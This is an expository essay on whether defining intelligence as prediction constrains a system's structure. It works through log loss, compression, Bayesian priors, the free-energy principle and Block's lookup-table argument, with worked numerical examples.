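# Does defining intelligence as prediction say anything about its structure?

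## What it means to define intelligence as prediction

Many researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science hold that intelligence is wholly or mainly the ability to predict well. Even if they are right, it is unclear how much the definition implies about the structure of an intelligent system. Critics argue that it implies nothing, because anyone can describe almost any behaviour as a prediction task, so the definition excludes no candidate.

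Defining intelligence as prediction makes it a matter of degree. One system is more intelligent than another if it more accurately predicts, or better compresses, what it will observe. The observations come from a source, which is any process whose outputs the system has to predict, such as the weather, a person typing, or a predator choosing its next move.

### The advocates

The boldest version of this definition comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google whose team built next-word prediction for the Android keyboard. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he traces the idea to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. In the introduction to the online Antikythera edition, he posits that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, rather than a side effect of solving it. His main evidence is language. To finish the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height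 of Mount Kilimanjaro is", a system needs to know the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, then divide. To finish one about what Jen's friends decided to do after her dog died, it needs to guess what the friends think Jen is feeling. He concludes that next-word prediction includes every task a person can do at a keyboard, because any test that can be put into words can be written as a blank to fill in. He and most of his colleagues had thought real intelligence would need something more in the code, until LaMDA, a large next-word predictor that Google trained in 2021, proved able to hold conversations and perform a wide range of tasks.

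His formal definition of intelligence is broader than that argument, though. He defines it as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". In a 2026 interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he shortens this to P(future | past), the probability of what comes next given what came before. He then says that a brain exists to predict the futures that would follow from its different possible actions and to pick the better one. Picking a future is steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a preferred outcome. A system could in principle predict extremely well without steering at all.

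In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) start from animals. An animal has to keep its internal state within bounds in a changing world that it only partly knows, and accurate predictions let it prepare actions that save energy. They count transfer as part of accuracy, so the animal must also abstract from what it learned in one setting and fit that abstraction to the details of another. In their view, large language models are impressive at abstraction but poor at fitting abstractions back to details. Their account is therefore one of adaptive control driven by prediction, and they write that "prediction is not everything to adaptive behaviour".

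David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, comes closest to bare prediction. Rival measures score a system by the goals it reaches, and Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, objects that they mix up brains and brawn. Suppose two agents form the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres and only one is strong enough to carry it out. A goal-based measure ranks the strong one as more intelligent. Gamez scores predictions alone, and he compares them with the agent's own later internal states, because a robot, a dog and a human in one room do not sense the same room. His score for an agent in environment *e* is

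$$PI_e=\frac{K}{L}\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\bigl(1-H(P_{i,t},\,I_{i,t})\bigr)$$

Here *P* is the probability distribution the agent predicted for internal state *i* at time *t*, *I* is the distribution that occurred, and *s* runs over the environment states the agent can tell apart. *H* is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for a complete mismatch. The factor *K/L* is the compressed length of the predictions divided by their uncompressed length, so success in a monotonous environment adds little to the score. This factor stands in for Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string), which no algorithm can compute in general. When Gamez adds up scores from several environments, he discounts overlap, with a discount factor of about one half for two near-identical mazes.

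Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent that explores mazes and predicts what its four sensors will register after each move. In *P*, Gamez (2025) presents a later version as a possible single scale for humans, animals and machines, and adds an agent that predicts time-series data. These small demonstrations show that the measure can be computed, but not that it tracks what people mean by intelligence. Gamez gives an example where it doesn't. A program that fills its memory with counters, each rising by one at every step, predicts all of them perfectly and gets a high score, although it has no information about its surroundings. He suggests weighting each internal state by its statistical connection to the environment. He also concedes a point that helps the critics, which is that an observer has to decide which physical states of a brain or computer count as predictions.

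### Log loss, and why predicting is compressing

Most of the theory in this area uses log loss, a different penalty from Gamez's. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so an outcome given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one given probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits.

Suppose two predictors forecast the weather for eight days, and each day is sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Predictor A has no information about the climate and gives each outcome a probability of 1/4. Predictor B gives sun the highest probability.

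| Weather | Days | A's probability | A's loss per day | B's probability | B's loss per day | B's code word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Cloudy | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| Rain | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| Snow | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

A's total is 16 bits. B's is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. The 2-bit difference is A's regret relative to B, its extra log loss on the same data. If it had snowed on all eight days, B's total would have been 24 bits and A's would still have been 16. A predictor that gave snow zero probability would have had an infinite loss.

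The last column shows how log loss relates to compression. We can store the weather record with B's code words, which are shorter for weather to which B assigns a higher probability. No code word is the beginning of another, so the digits need no separators. The stored record is 14 binary digits long, exactly B's log loss. The best code for A's probabilities uses two digits a day, for a total of 16.

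In general, a coder can give an event of probability *p* a code word of about −log₂ *p* bits. Rounding to whole bits wastes a fraction of a bit per event unless the probabilities are powers of one half, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence at once and brings the total to within about two bits of the total log loss. To recover the data, the decoder runs the same predictor on the part it has already decoded, obtains the same probabilities, and uses them to decode the next item. Any such code can also be turned into a predictor by giving each event the probability 2 to the power of minus its code length, so lowering the log loss and shrinking the file are equivalent.

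The tradition of measuring intelligence by text compression rests on this equivalence. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued in 1999 that compressing text optimally is at least as hard as passing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has rewarded programs that compress a fixed extract of Wikipedia without losing any characters. The score includes the size of both the compressed file and the decompression program, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the program.

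### Programs and inductive bias

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows to turn an input into an output. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, once someone has translated it into the right instructions. A computer needs surprisingly little to be universal. Agüera y Arcas describes to the Poggio Lab a language of eight instructions that do little more than move a head along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, and jump to another instruction. This language is universal if the tape is unlimited.

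Any predictor that a computer can run is a program, and many programs fit any finite stretch of data equally well. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the rule is doubling, and with 7 if each step is one larger than the last. Since both rules fit the data, a learner that expects 8 is relying on an inductive bias, which is a ranking of hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Defining intelligence as prediction does not specify this ranking, whereas Solomonoff induction does, because it mixes the predictions of all programs and gives short ones more weight.

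### Three senses of "structure"

Two pocket calculators can compute the same function even if their internal parts have almost nothing in common. One might add digit by digit and carry, while the other looks up each answer in a table of every sum that fits on its display. Whether they have the same structure may depend on whether "structure" means the function they compute or the way they compute it.

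Calculators do not learn, so a third meaning needs a different pair of machines. Two machines could learn addition from examples with sums below 100 and both get every example right. Given 250 + 250, one might then answer 500 and the other 99, because the first favoured rules that apply to sums of any size and the second favoured rules that cap the answer. The machines differ in the patterns they favoured before seeing data, and their results on the examples could not show this difference.

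The definition could say something about structure in three senses: it could constrain the function a system computes, the patterns the system favours in advance (its inductive bias), or the parts and representations by which it works. The critics' complaint differs in strength across the three. Agüera y Arcas, the definition's best-known advocate, agrees with them about the parts. He writes that two functions are equivalent if their outputs are indistinguishable given the same inputs, and that an artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes is a kidney if it does a kidney's work. He tells the Poggio Lab that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has no "magic key" in it, and that large recurrent or convolutional networks work in much the same way, with differences in efficiency. Since he already accepts that prediction doesn't specify the parts, critics have to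 argue instead that the definition fails to pick out a function, which he needs it to do, or that it doesn't constrain inductive bias.

### A definition is not a theory

"Intelligence is prediction" can also be either a definition, which fixes how to use a word and can be useful or useless but hardly false, or an empirical theory, which can be false. Predictive processing is such a theory. On the standard version that Poth and colleagues describe, higher levels of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send back only the errors. If neuroscientists found no such signals, the theory would be wrong, but the definition would be unaffected. Gamez proposes his measure even though he thinks there is little evidence for predictive theories of the brain. The LaMDA story is likewise evidence for an empirical claim, that training on next-word prediction yields general ability. It would be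 just as striking to someone who defined intelligence as reaching goals.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes its method for judging a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced similar confusion over the word "probability". Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory, and he judged that by four tests.

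Similarity to ordinary use requires that the new concept work in most cases where people used the old one, but not all. Zoologists, for example, benefited from adopting a concept of fish that excludes whales. Exactness requires unambiguous rules of use, which "the ability to understand and learn well" lacks. A fruitful concept appears in many general laws. Carnap recalled psychological scores that were precisely defined but turned out to be unrelated to anything else, so researchers dropped them. Simplicity matters least and mostly helps in choosing between concepts that meet the other criteria equally well.

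Chen applies these tests to six definitions of intelligence and rates prediction high on fruitfulness, since it is easy to check whether a forecast came true, and high on simplicity. It does worse on similarity, because predicting that one will be late for class does not explain why one starts to run. Chen therefore defines intelligence as predicting accurately and benefiting from the prediction. The complaint about exactness is that people forecast "a better harvest" where machines give numbers. That seems weak, because a person can put a probability on a better harvest, as on any other event. Gamez's admission that an observer chooses which states are predictions threatens exactness much more seriously.

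None of the four tests requires a definition to describe the parts of the thing it defines. Temperature, Chen's example of a fruitful quantity, applies to every ordinary object without specifying what the object is made of. It is useful because objects differ in temperature and those differences appear in laws. A prediction-based definition could likewise apply to everything and still be useful. It would fail if someone could rank any system highest by choosing a convenient source or a convenient rule for what counts as a prediction.

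## The conceptual argument that any notion of intelligence can be written as prediction

A convenient source is easy to find. The critics' argument amounts to a method for finding one, and the method works for any notion of intelligence on which some answers count as good.

1. Take such a notion and list the good answers in each situation. A situation might be a chess position, an exam question or a set of symptoms.
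2. Turn the list into probabilities. If one answer is best, give it probability 1. If two are equally good, give each of them 1/2.
3. Build a source that presents a situation and then emits an answer with those probabilities.
4. Ask each system to predict the source's answers, and work out its expected log loss, which is its average log loss when each answer comes up as often as the source's probabilities imply.
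5. The system with the lowest expected log loss is the one whose probabilities match the source's. It puts all its probability on the good answers, so it is also the system that counts as most intelligent under the original notion.

For any system, we can also construct a source on which no predictor does better, by drawing the source's outputs from the system's own probabilities. For example, one system might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each whatever the question. If the source emits "yes" and "no" at random, equally often, no predictor can do better than this system, so it ranks highest. A definition that equates intelligence with predicting well but doesn't specify what to predict is therefore vacuous.

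### Why matching the source gives the lowest loss

The recipe depends on the claim that no predictor can beat the source's own probabilities. The proof is short. Consider one situation, and suppose the source emits answer *i* with probability *qᵢ* while the predictor gives it probability *pᵢ*. The predictor's expected log loss is Σ *qᵢ*(−log₂ *pᵢ*). A predictor that used *q* itself would have an expected log loss of Σ *qᵢ*(−log₂ *qᵢ*). The difference is the first predictor's expected regret:

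$$\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;=\;-\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\;\ge\;-\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)\;=\;\frac{1}{\ln 2}\Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i\Bigr)\;\ge\;0$$

The sums run over the answers the source can emit. The first inequality holds because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1, and the two are equal only at *x* = 1. The second holds because probabilities add up to at most 1. So the expected regret is never negative, and is zero only if *pᵢ* = *qᵢ* for every answer. A predictor that gives zero probability to something the source can emit has an infinite expected loss. When there are many situations, we average over them, and the best predictor is the one that matches the source in every situation that can arise.

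### Writing tasks as sequences

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) writes, "All induction problems can be phrased as sequence prediction tasks". He includes classification, which doesn't look like prediction at first. To phrase spam filtering this way, we can write out a message, then its label, then the next message and its label, and so on. The symbol after each new message is its label, so predicting that symbol classifies the message. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is more cautious. He works with the prediction of a growing sequence of zeros and ones, and thinks this set-up might deserve to be called universal to the extent that other learning problems can be "coded back" into it.

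Hutter himself holds that game playing and optimization "cannot be reduced to induction systems". A player's moves change what the player sees next, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't change the weather. He illustrates this with two imaginary environments. In one, choosing 0 as the first action leads to a reward at every later step, and choosing 1 leads to no reward ever. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and if its first action is wrong, it never gets a reward. A predictor that guesses wrong once can still get the next symbol right. Hutter therefore builds a separate theory for agents, called AIXI, which adds actions and rewards to prediction.

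The recipe works even for a game like chess, because the notion we started from already lists the best move in each position. The source only has to emit that move, and whoever wrote the list has done all the looking ahead. Building the source for perfect chess therefore takes a perfect chess player, and once we have one, it doesn't help to learn that an intelligent system would predict its moves. For many other tasks, nobody can write the list. Hutter remarks that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem well is a challenge.

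### One chess position, two rankings

Suppose a chess position has two reasonable moves, *a* and *b*, and *a* is stronger. If chess intelligence means finding the best move, the source always emits *a*. If it means saying what a typical club player would do, the source emits *a* 40% of the time and *b* 60% of the time, matching how often club players choose each move. System S gives *a* a probability of 0.9 and *b* 0.1. System T gives *a* 0.4 and *b* 0.6.

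| Source | S's expected log loss | T's expected log loss | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move (always *a*) | 0.15 bits | 1.32 bits | S |
| Club player (*a* 40%, *b* 60%) | 2.05 bits | 0.97 bits | T |

On the best-move source, each system's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to *a*. On the club-player source, we average the loss over both moves. S's average loss is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 3.32 = 2.05 bits, mostly because its loss is 3.32 bits whenever the club player picks *b*. T's average loss is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.97 bits, which is the lowest any predictor could have on this source, since T's probabilities equal the source's.

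The ranking flips although neither system has changed. Both notions are sensible. A grandmaster preparing for a title match would want S, and someone designing a practice opponent for beginners might want T. They could agree that the better predictor is the more intelligent system and still disagree about which system that is, only because they chose different sources.

The proof only establishes which system ranks first, so the recipe can misrank the others, a weakness the example doesn't show. Suppose one system gives the best move a probability of 0.9 and a move that loses the queen 0.1, while another gives the best move 0.6 and a nearly equal move 0.4. On the best-move source, the first has the lower log loss, 0.15 bits against 0.74. Yet if both systems choose their moves at random according to these probabilities, the first loses its queen one time in ten, and most chess players would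 prefer to play like the second. Changing the penalty can fix this. Hutter allows any penalty between 0 and 1 for each combination of a choice and an outcome, so losing the queen can get a high penalty and the nearly equal move almost none. The ranking then agrees with the chess players', but part of the notion's content is now in the penalty instead of the source.

### The same flexibility as a merit

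Chen treats the ease of translation as a point in favour of prediction. He argues that prediction can serve as an "implementation-level definition", one that explains how a system does what the rival definitions require. If intelligence is reaching goals, an agent reaches them by predicting what each action would lead to and choosing the best one. If it is adaptation, a well-adapted animal has low prediction error in its environment. If it is efficient learning, an efficient learner is one whose predictions quickly become accurate. Solving an IQ test problem is predicting the best answer, and running a shop at a profit is predicting the best course of action.

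The last two translations restate the recipe. "Predicting the best answer" to an exam question means answering it, with the examiner's marking scheme as the source. Since the recipe can rewrite any notion that judges answers as prediction, its success is no evidence that prediction is more fundamental than the alternatives. Other concepts can also be used this way. Hutter writes that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function. A predictor is a utility maximizer if we define its utility as minus its log loss.

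Chen's most revealing case is a comedian who wants to slip and fall at the perfect moment. Explaining this with rewards would require a complicated reward function that makes falls usually bad but this one good. Chen prefers to describe the comedian as trying to match his own prediction of the perfect fall. That is simpler, but if the comedian had stayed on his feet, someone could have said that he was matching a prediction of staying upright. The description rules out an outcome only if we learn the prediction from another source, such as the script. It also stretches the word "prediction" to cover steering, since the comedian makes his prediction come true. A stagehand who has seen the show fifty times can predict the fall to the second without being able to perform it.

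One part of Chen's account goes beyond redescription. He argues that an agent that skips the prediction step would effectively act at random, which is a claim about how agents work and could be false. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it turns the heating on at the right times without forecasting anything. A defender could reply that the thermostat's target temperature is a prediction, but this saves the claim only by making "prediction" cover everything.

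### Bayesian rationality and the convenient prior

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about Bayesianism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change in response to evidence by a fixed rule. The probabilities she starts with are called her prior. The economist Max Albert, in *Bayesian learning and expectations formation: Anything goes* (1996), considers betting in a universe that is infinite in time but finite at each moment. He proves that for any betting strategy, there is a prior that makes it rational. Even if we know what someone wants and everything she has observed, we can't rule out any sequence of future choices. Albert concludes that no observation could refute the Bayesian account of learning, and that the account is also useless as advice because it doesn't rule out any betting strategy.

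Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, considers someone who decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose she carries it on every sunny day and leaves it at home whenever it rains. An observer who knows nothing about her preferences or beliefs can still describe her as rational. The observer assigns her a utility of 1 when she has the umbrella in rain or is without it in sunshine, and 0 otherwise. The observer then assumes that on each day she carried it, she believed rain had a probability of 3/4, and that on each day she left it at home, she believed the same of sunshine. Every choice she made then had an expected utility of 3/4, and the alternative would have had 1/4, whatever the actual weather. Zambrano proves that for any sequence of actions, some combination of preferences and prior will rationalize it in this way.

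Under log loss, the woman loses 2 bits a day, because every day she gave a probability of 1/4 to the weather that occurred. Someone who knows nothing and gives rain and sun 1/2 each loses 1 bit a day. A prediction-based definition with the weather as its source therefore ranks her below the person who knows nothing, even though she violates nothing in the Bayesian account.

That verdict assumes that she had those beliefs. Perhaps she likes to use the umbrella as a parasol in sunshine, in which case the same behaviour fits forecasts that were right every day. Fixing the source is therefore not enough if an observer infers the predictions from the behaviour, because the observer can choose predictions as freely as Albert chooses priors. We need a record of the predictions themselves. A language model provides one, since it outputs a probability for each possible next word. Getting such a record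 is much harder for animals, because an observer has to decide which physical states count as predictions, a problem that Gamez concedes.

One Bayesian reply to "anything goes" is to accept that the content comes from extra assumptions and then add some. Zambrano takes this view of his own result, which he calls an extreme benchmark. For example, if we know a person's preferences, we can rule out her choosing an action that is worse than another whatever the weather. If we know instead that she considers the order of wet and dry days irrelevant, and that her prior spreads over all long-run frequencies of rain, then her beliefs must approach the observed frequency. This rules out some combinations of preferences and behaviour. Economists went much further after 1961. As Albert describes in his 2001 chapter of the same title, they assumed that people know the true statistical model of their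 environment, so that their expectations equal the objective probabilities. This assumption restricts beliefs severely, but it may well be false.

The other reply is that a theory of reasoning doesn't have to supply the starting point. Sterkenburg describes an "establishment view" on which rationality requires coherent beliefs and a rule for updating them, while the prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. Some Bayesians compare this to logic, which determines what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept. Logic is still useful, so Albert's claim about advice is too strong. But on this view the content still lies in the prior, which is his main point. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to remove the freedom to choose a prior by fixing one universal prior, but it faces a version of the same charge, in the claim that every computable method approximates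 Solomonoff's.

### The free-energy principle and predictive coding

A second dispute concerns the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the fact that living things stay within narrow bounds. A fish out of water, or a person with a body temperature of 45°C, is in a state that is very improbable for creatures of that kind. Friston infers that organisms which persist must, on average, avoid surprising sensory input. Surprise here is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of the input *o* under the organism's model of the world, so it is log loss under another name. An organism can't easily calculate it, because many hidden causes could have produced the same input. The principle therefore uses free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise:

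$$F=-\log p(o)+\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}$$

Here *s* ranges over hidden states of the world, *q*(*s*) is the organism's current estimate of their probabilities, and *p*(*s* | *o*) is the correct estimate given the input *o*. The sum has the same form as the expected regret in the proof above, so it is never negative. An organism can lower *F* by improving its estimate, which shrinks the sum, or by acting to make its input less surprising.

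Critics have objected that an animal whose only aim was to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Defenders answer that real animals have models that predict they will eat and explore, so sitting hungry in the dark would be very surprising. This answer is reasonable, but it shows how much freedom the free-energy principle leaves, because we can always credit an animal with a model that predicts whatever it did. Friston accepts that no experiment could falsify the principle, which he compares to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. He thinks experiments should test the specific models people build with the free-energy principle. The comparison seems fair, but it means that someone has to write down an animal's model before the free-energy principle describes the animal, just as a physicist has to write down a pendulum's energies before applying Hamilton's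 principle to it.

Predictive coding is a specific proposal of that kind. It is the circuit-level version of the predictive processing theory described earlier, and it holds that some connections in the brain carry predictions and separate ones carry errors. Chen draws a related contrast when he says that predictive processing explains how a brain reduces surprise more concretely than the free-energy principle does. He suggests testing it with mismatch negativity, a change in the brain's electrical activity when an odd tone interrupts a run of identical ones. The test is imperfect because neurons whose response to the repeated tone has weakened would also respond more strongly to a new one. Still, if careful experiments found no circuits for signalling errors, predictive coding would be wrong about the brain. That result wouldn't refute the free-energy principle, which doesn't specify any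 circuits. A prediction-based definition of intelligence doesn't specify any either, so evidence for predictive coding can't answer the charge that the definition is vacuous.

### Once someone fixes the source, the scores are objective

Defenders of prediction-based definitions can first point out that the scores aren't a matter of opinion, even though the source can be chosen freely. Anyone who has the two chess systems' probabilities and the club players' frequencies will calculate 2.05 bits and 0.97 bits. Someone who prefers the best-move source is asking a different question, which also has a definite answer.

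This is correct, and it yields a result about structure in the sense of the function a system computes. By the proof, all systems with the lowest possible expected log loss give the same probabilities in every situation that the source presents with positive probability. The systems can differ in any way in situations that the source never presents. For example, two perfect predictors of one club's games might give completely different predictions for a position that never comes up there, because their inductive biases differ. They could also have entirely different internal parts.

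We can't tell from this reply which source matters, and "intelligence is prediction" gives a different definition of intelligence for each source we could choose.

### Taking the observable world as the source

Some advocates specify what the system should predict. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) chooses the system's own future sensory signals. It argues that engineers can optimize a system for any fixed test, such as chess, without making it more generally able. It concludes that a general system needs an objective that doesn't rely on meanings supplied from outside, and that predicting its own future signals is one such objective. However, the paper also holds that prediction alone does not constitute intelligence.

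This choice matters in the chess example. A camera above a chess board records the moves that people make, but it doesn't record which move is best, because someone has to add that label from outside. At a chess club, then, the source is the club player, and T ranks above S. Many people would say that this ranking of chess intelligence is backwards. A defender could answer that a good predictor must also forecast who wins, which takes some knowledge of which moves are strong. The two sides now disagree about something definite, so the definition is no longer vacuous.

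The world also counts as a single source of signals only once someone specifies the sensors, the place and the length of time. A mole and a hawk in the same field receive very different signals. And since a system's actions affect its signals, it could improve its score by shutting out its sensory input, which is the dark room problem again. Gamez's measure counters this by giving less credit for success in a monotonous environment. Any definition based on the system's own signals needs some rule of this kind, which someone also has to choose.

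If the stream of signals is rich enough, defining intelligence as prediction tells us something about the function that a very good predictor computes. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the risks of AI, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will probably make similar predictions, although they may steer towards quite different outcomes. Its example is a model that predicts the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Almost any model that gets good at this will produce similar outputs, while bad models can fail in more varied ways. The convergence therefore applies much less to mediocre systems than to the best ones. It is also a convergence of outputs, so systems that make similar predictions could still have different internal parts.

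A prediction score reflects a learner's inductive bias only if scoring starts early. A learner that favours the wrong patterns may catch up after enough data, and a test at the end of training won't show that it was behind. Its total log loss, counted from the first observation, still includes the extra bits it lost before catching up. A definition based on this total rewards a bias that suits the world, but it doesn't specify what that bias is.

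### A definition need not describe a mechanism

Finally, defenders can deny that a definition should explain how an intelligent system works, and cite temperature as a precedent. This defends the definition's usefulness by giving up any claim about internal parts. It also doesn't answer the vacuity argument by itself, because other thermometers can show that a temperature reading is false, while the recipe can give any system the highest score.

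A definition of intelligence can mention structure and still leave a system's parts mostly unspecified. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a system's capacity, within limited resources, to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness. The structure must contain distinctions about the world that help the system act, so a large random table doesn't qualify just because it has many internal states. But the structure may be explicit or implicit, learned or evolved, and located in one place or spread over a group.

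This definition also exposes a limit of the recipe. If two systems give the same probabilities in every situation, they have the same log loss on every source, so no choice of source can rank one above the other, even if one uses a thousand times as much energy and memory. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* can rank them because it counts energy, time and memory. The recipe covers only notions that depend on a system's answers alone, so it is too strong to claim that any notion of intelligence can be written as prediction.

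## Test cases: forecasters, lookup tables and systems with goals

Critics have described several cases in which a prediction-based definition of intelligence seems to misclassify a system. A definition that excluded nothing would have no counterexamples, so this one must have some content in those cases. That content comes from the source being predicted in each case, such as tomorrow's weather or one side of a conversation. A defender can often avoid the counterexample by choosing another source, as the vacuity argument allows, but the new source usually adds an idea about intelligence that "predicts well" did not contain.

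### A forecaster that does nothing else

A weather model turns measurements of the air into probabilities of rain. If the source is the weather, the model predicts better than nearly every human and so counts as more intelligent. Chen objects that most people don't consider a forecasting system intelligent at all.

A defender of the definition can broaden the source being predicted. Suppose it mixes daily weather with English text, and that the model loses 0.5 bits on each day's weather while a person loses 0.8. The model has no information about English, so it loses 4.75 bits per letter, while the person loses 1.3, the higher of Shannon's estimates. The person has the lower total loss if there is one day of weather for each letter (2.1 bits against 5.25), but the model does if there are twelve (10.75 against 10.9). The ranking depends on the mixture, so whoever chooses the mixture is also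 taking a view on how broad intelligence should be.

It may be simpler to accept what the definition implies and call the weather model intelligent in one narrow domain. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the stock market this way, as something that predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual and does little else. People who find this odd might be reacting to the model's narrowness rather than to the fact that it doesn't act. A system that forecast weather, wars and conversations better than anyone would strike many of them as intelligent even if it only answered questions.

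### Two people and one umbrella

To test whether action matters, we need two systems that make the same predictions. Chen describes two people who both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If the source is the weather, they have the same log loss, so the definition counts them as equally intelligent. Most of us would say the one who stayed dry acted more intelligently. We know both forecasts in this example, whereas in Zambrano's an observer had to guess the umbrella carrier's forecasts from her behaviour.

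Making each person's own future sensations the source doesn't help, because the one who left the umbrella at home can correctly predict getting wet. To separate the two people, the source would have to be what a sensible person does on a rainy day. But whoever builds that source has to decide that staying dry is sensible, which it might not be for someone on the way to a swim, so the defender is presenting a preference as a fact to predict.

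*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) changes the meaning of accuracy instead, treating an organism's predictions as accurate only to the extent that they are useful for action. It judges actions by the organism's needs and surroundings. An unused forecast of rain could then count as less accurate than the same forecast put to use. But this gives up the main attraction of scoring predictions, that we can check a forecast of rain by looking at the sky.

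### The giant lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. A large team lists all the conversations that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine never gives a foolish answer, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

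The machine becomes a predictor if the programmers also store a probability for each reply. Block suggests that they might imitate his Aunt Bertha. If the table stores the true probability of each of her replies, no predictor of those replies can have a lower expected log loss.

Changing the source would expose a simpler trick that Block describes. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly. If he had to name a move before the other grandmaster had made one, he would have nothing to copy. The lookup table doesn't depend on anyone during the test, so isolating it makes no difference. A table built for an hour-long conversation would run out of entries in a longer one, but Block replies that the team could build one for any fixed length, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. If the table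 covers every situation that can arise, changing the source cannot distinguish it from a thinking system that gives the same probabilities.

The defender can do better by penalizing the table for its size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The Hutter Prize already adds the size of the decompression program to the score, and a similar rule would rank the table last. However, the score would then depend on what is inside a system as well as on its predictions, so anyone who adds such a rule has conceded that internal processes matter. Block makes this point about a related proposal, that intelligent systems must avoid searches that need exponentially growing amounts of computation.

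The concession is small, because ruling out one kind of machinery doesn't require any other particular kind. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He also thinks a limit on search wouldn't be enough. He imagines a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed, and he denies that it is intelligent. This example is much less persuasive than the lookup table, because the simulation reproduces everything that happens in your brain and it isn't obvious what is missing.

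Block argues that the table doesn't have to be physically possible, since a definition of a concept should hold in any case we can coherently describe. This is a good reply to someone who claims to have analysed what "intelligent" means. It has less force against Gamez and Chen, who want to replace the everyday concept with one that works in most of the cases where people use it, since nobody has encountered a table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block anticipates this defence and answers that nobody has given a reason to expect a purely behavioural definition to be useful in science. The theorems connecting log loss with compression give at least some reason to expect prediction-based definitions to be useful.

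### Adding steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deal with the umbrella case by dividing intelligence into prediction and steering. They argue that prediction has one correct target, but their argument depends on the choice of penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a probability of 0.8, and we reward her with whatever probability she gave to the outcome. If she reports 0.8, her expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (If Anyone Builds It, the supplement to their book, gives 0.64, which omits the second product.) If she claims to be certain the event will happen, her expected reward rises to 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating.

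Log loss removes this incentive. It also gives the same total whether we ask in one question if the sky will be blue and the ground dry, or ask about the sky and then the ground. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, log loss is the only scoring rule with both properties. Their claim that very good predictors converge relies on this. But the claim assumes that the predictors are predicting the same source, so it doesn't settle whether a chess predictor should forecast the best move or the club player's.

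Systems that steer well need not steer toward the same outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the division between prediction and steering with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Observations can be used to correct the probabilities, but the utility function can rank outcomes in any order.

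Adding steering to the definition lets it handle the umbrella case. The two people predict equally well. If both want to stay dry, one of them steers better, but if one enjoys the rain, both may be steering well. We have to know a person's goal before we can score their steering, so the goal is now a second free choice in the definition, in addition to the source.

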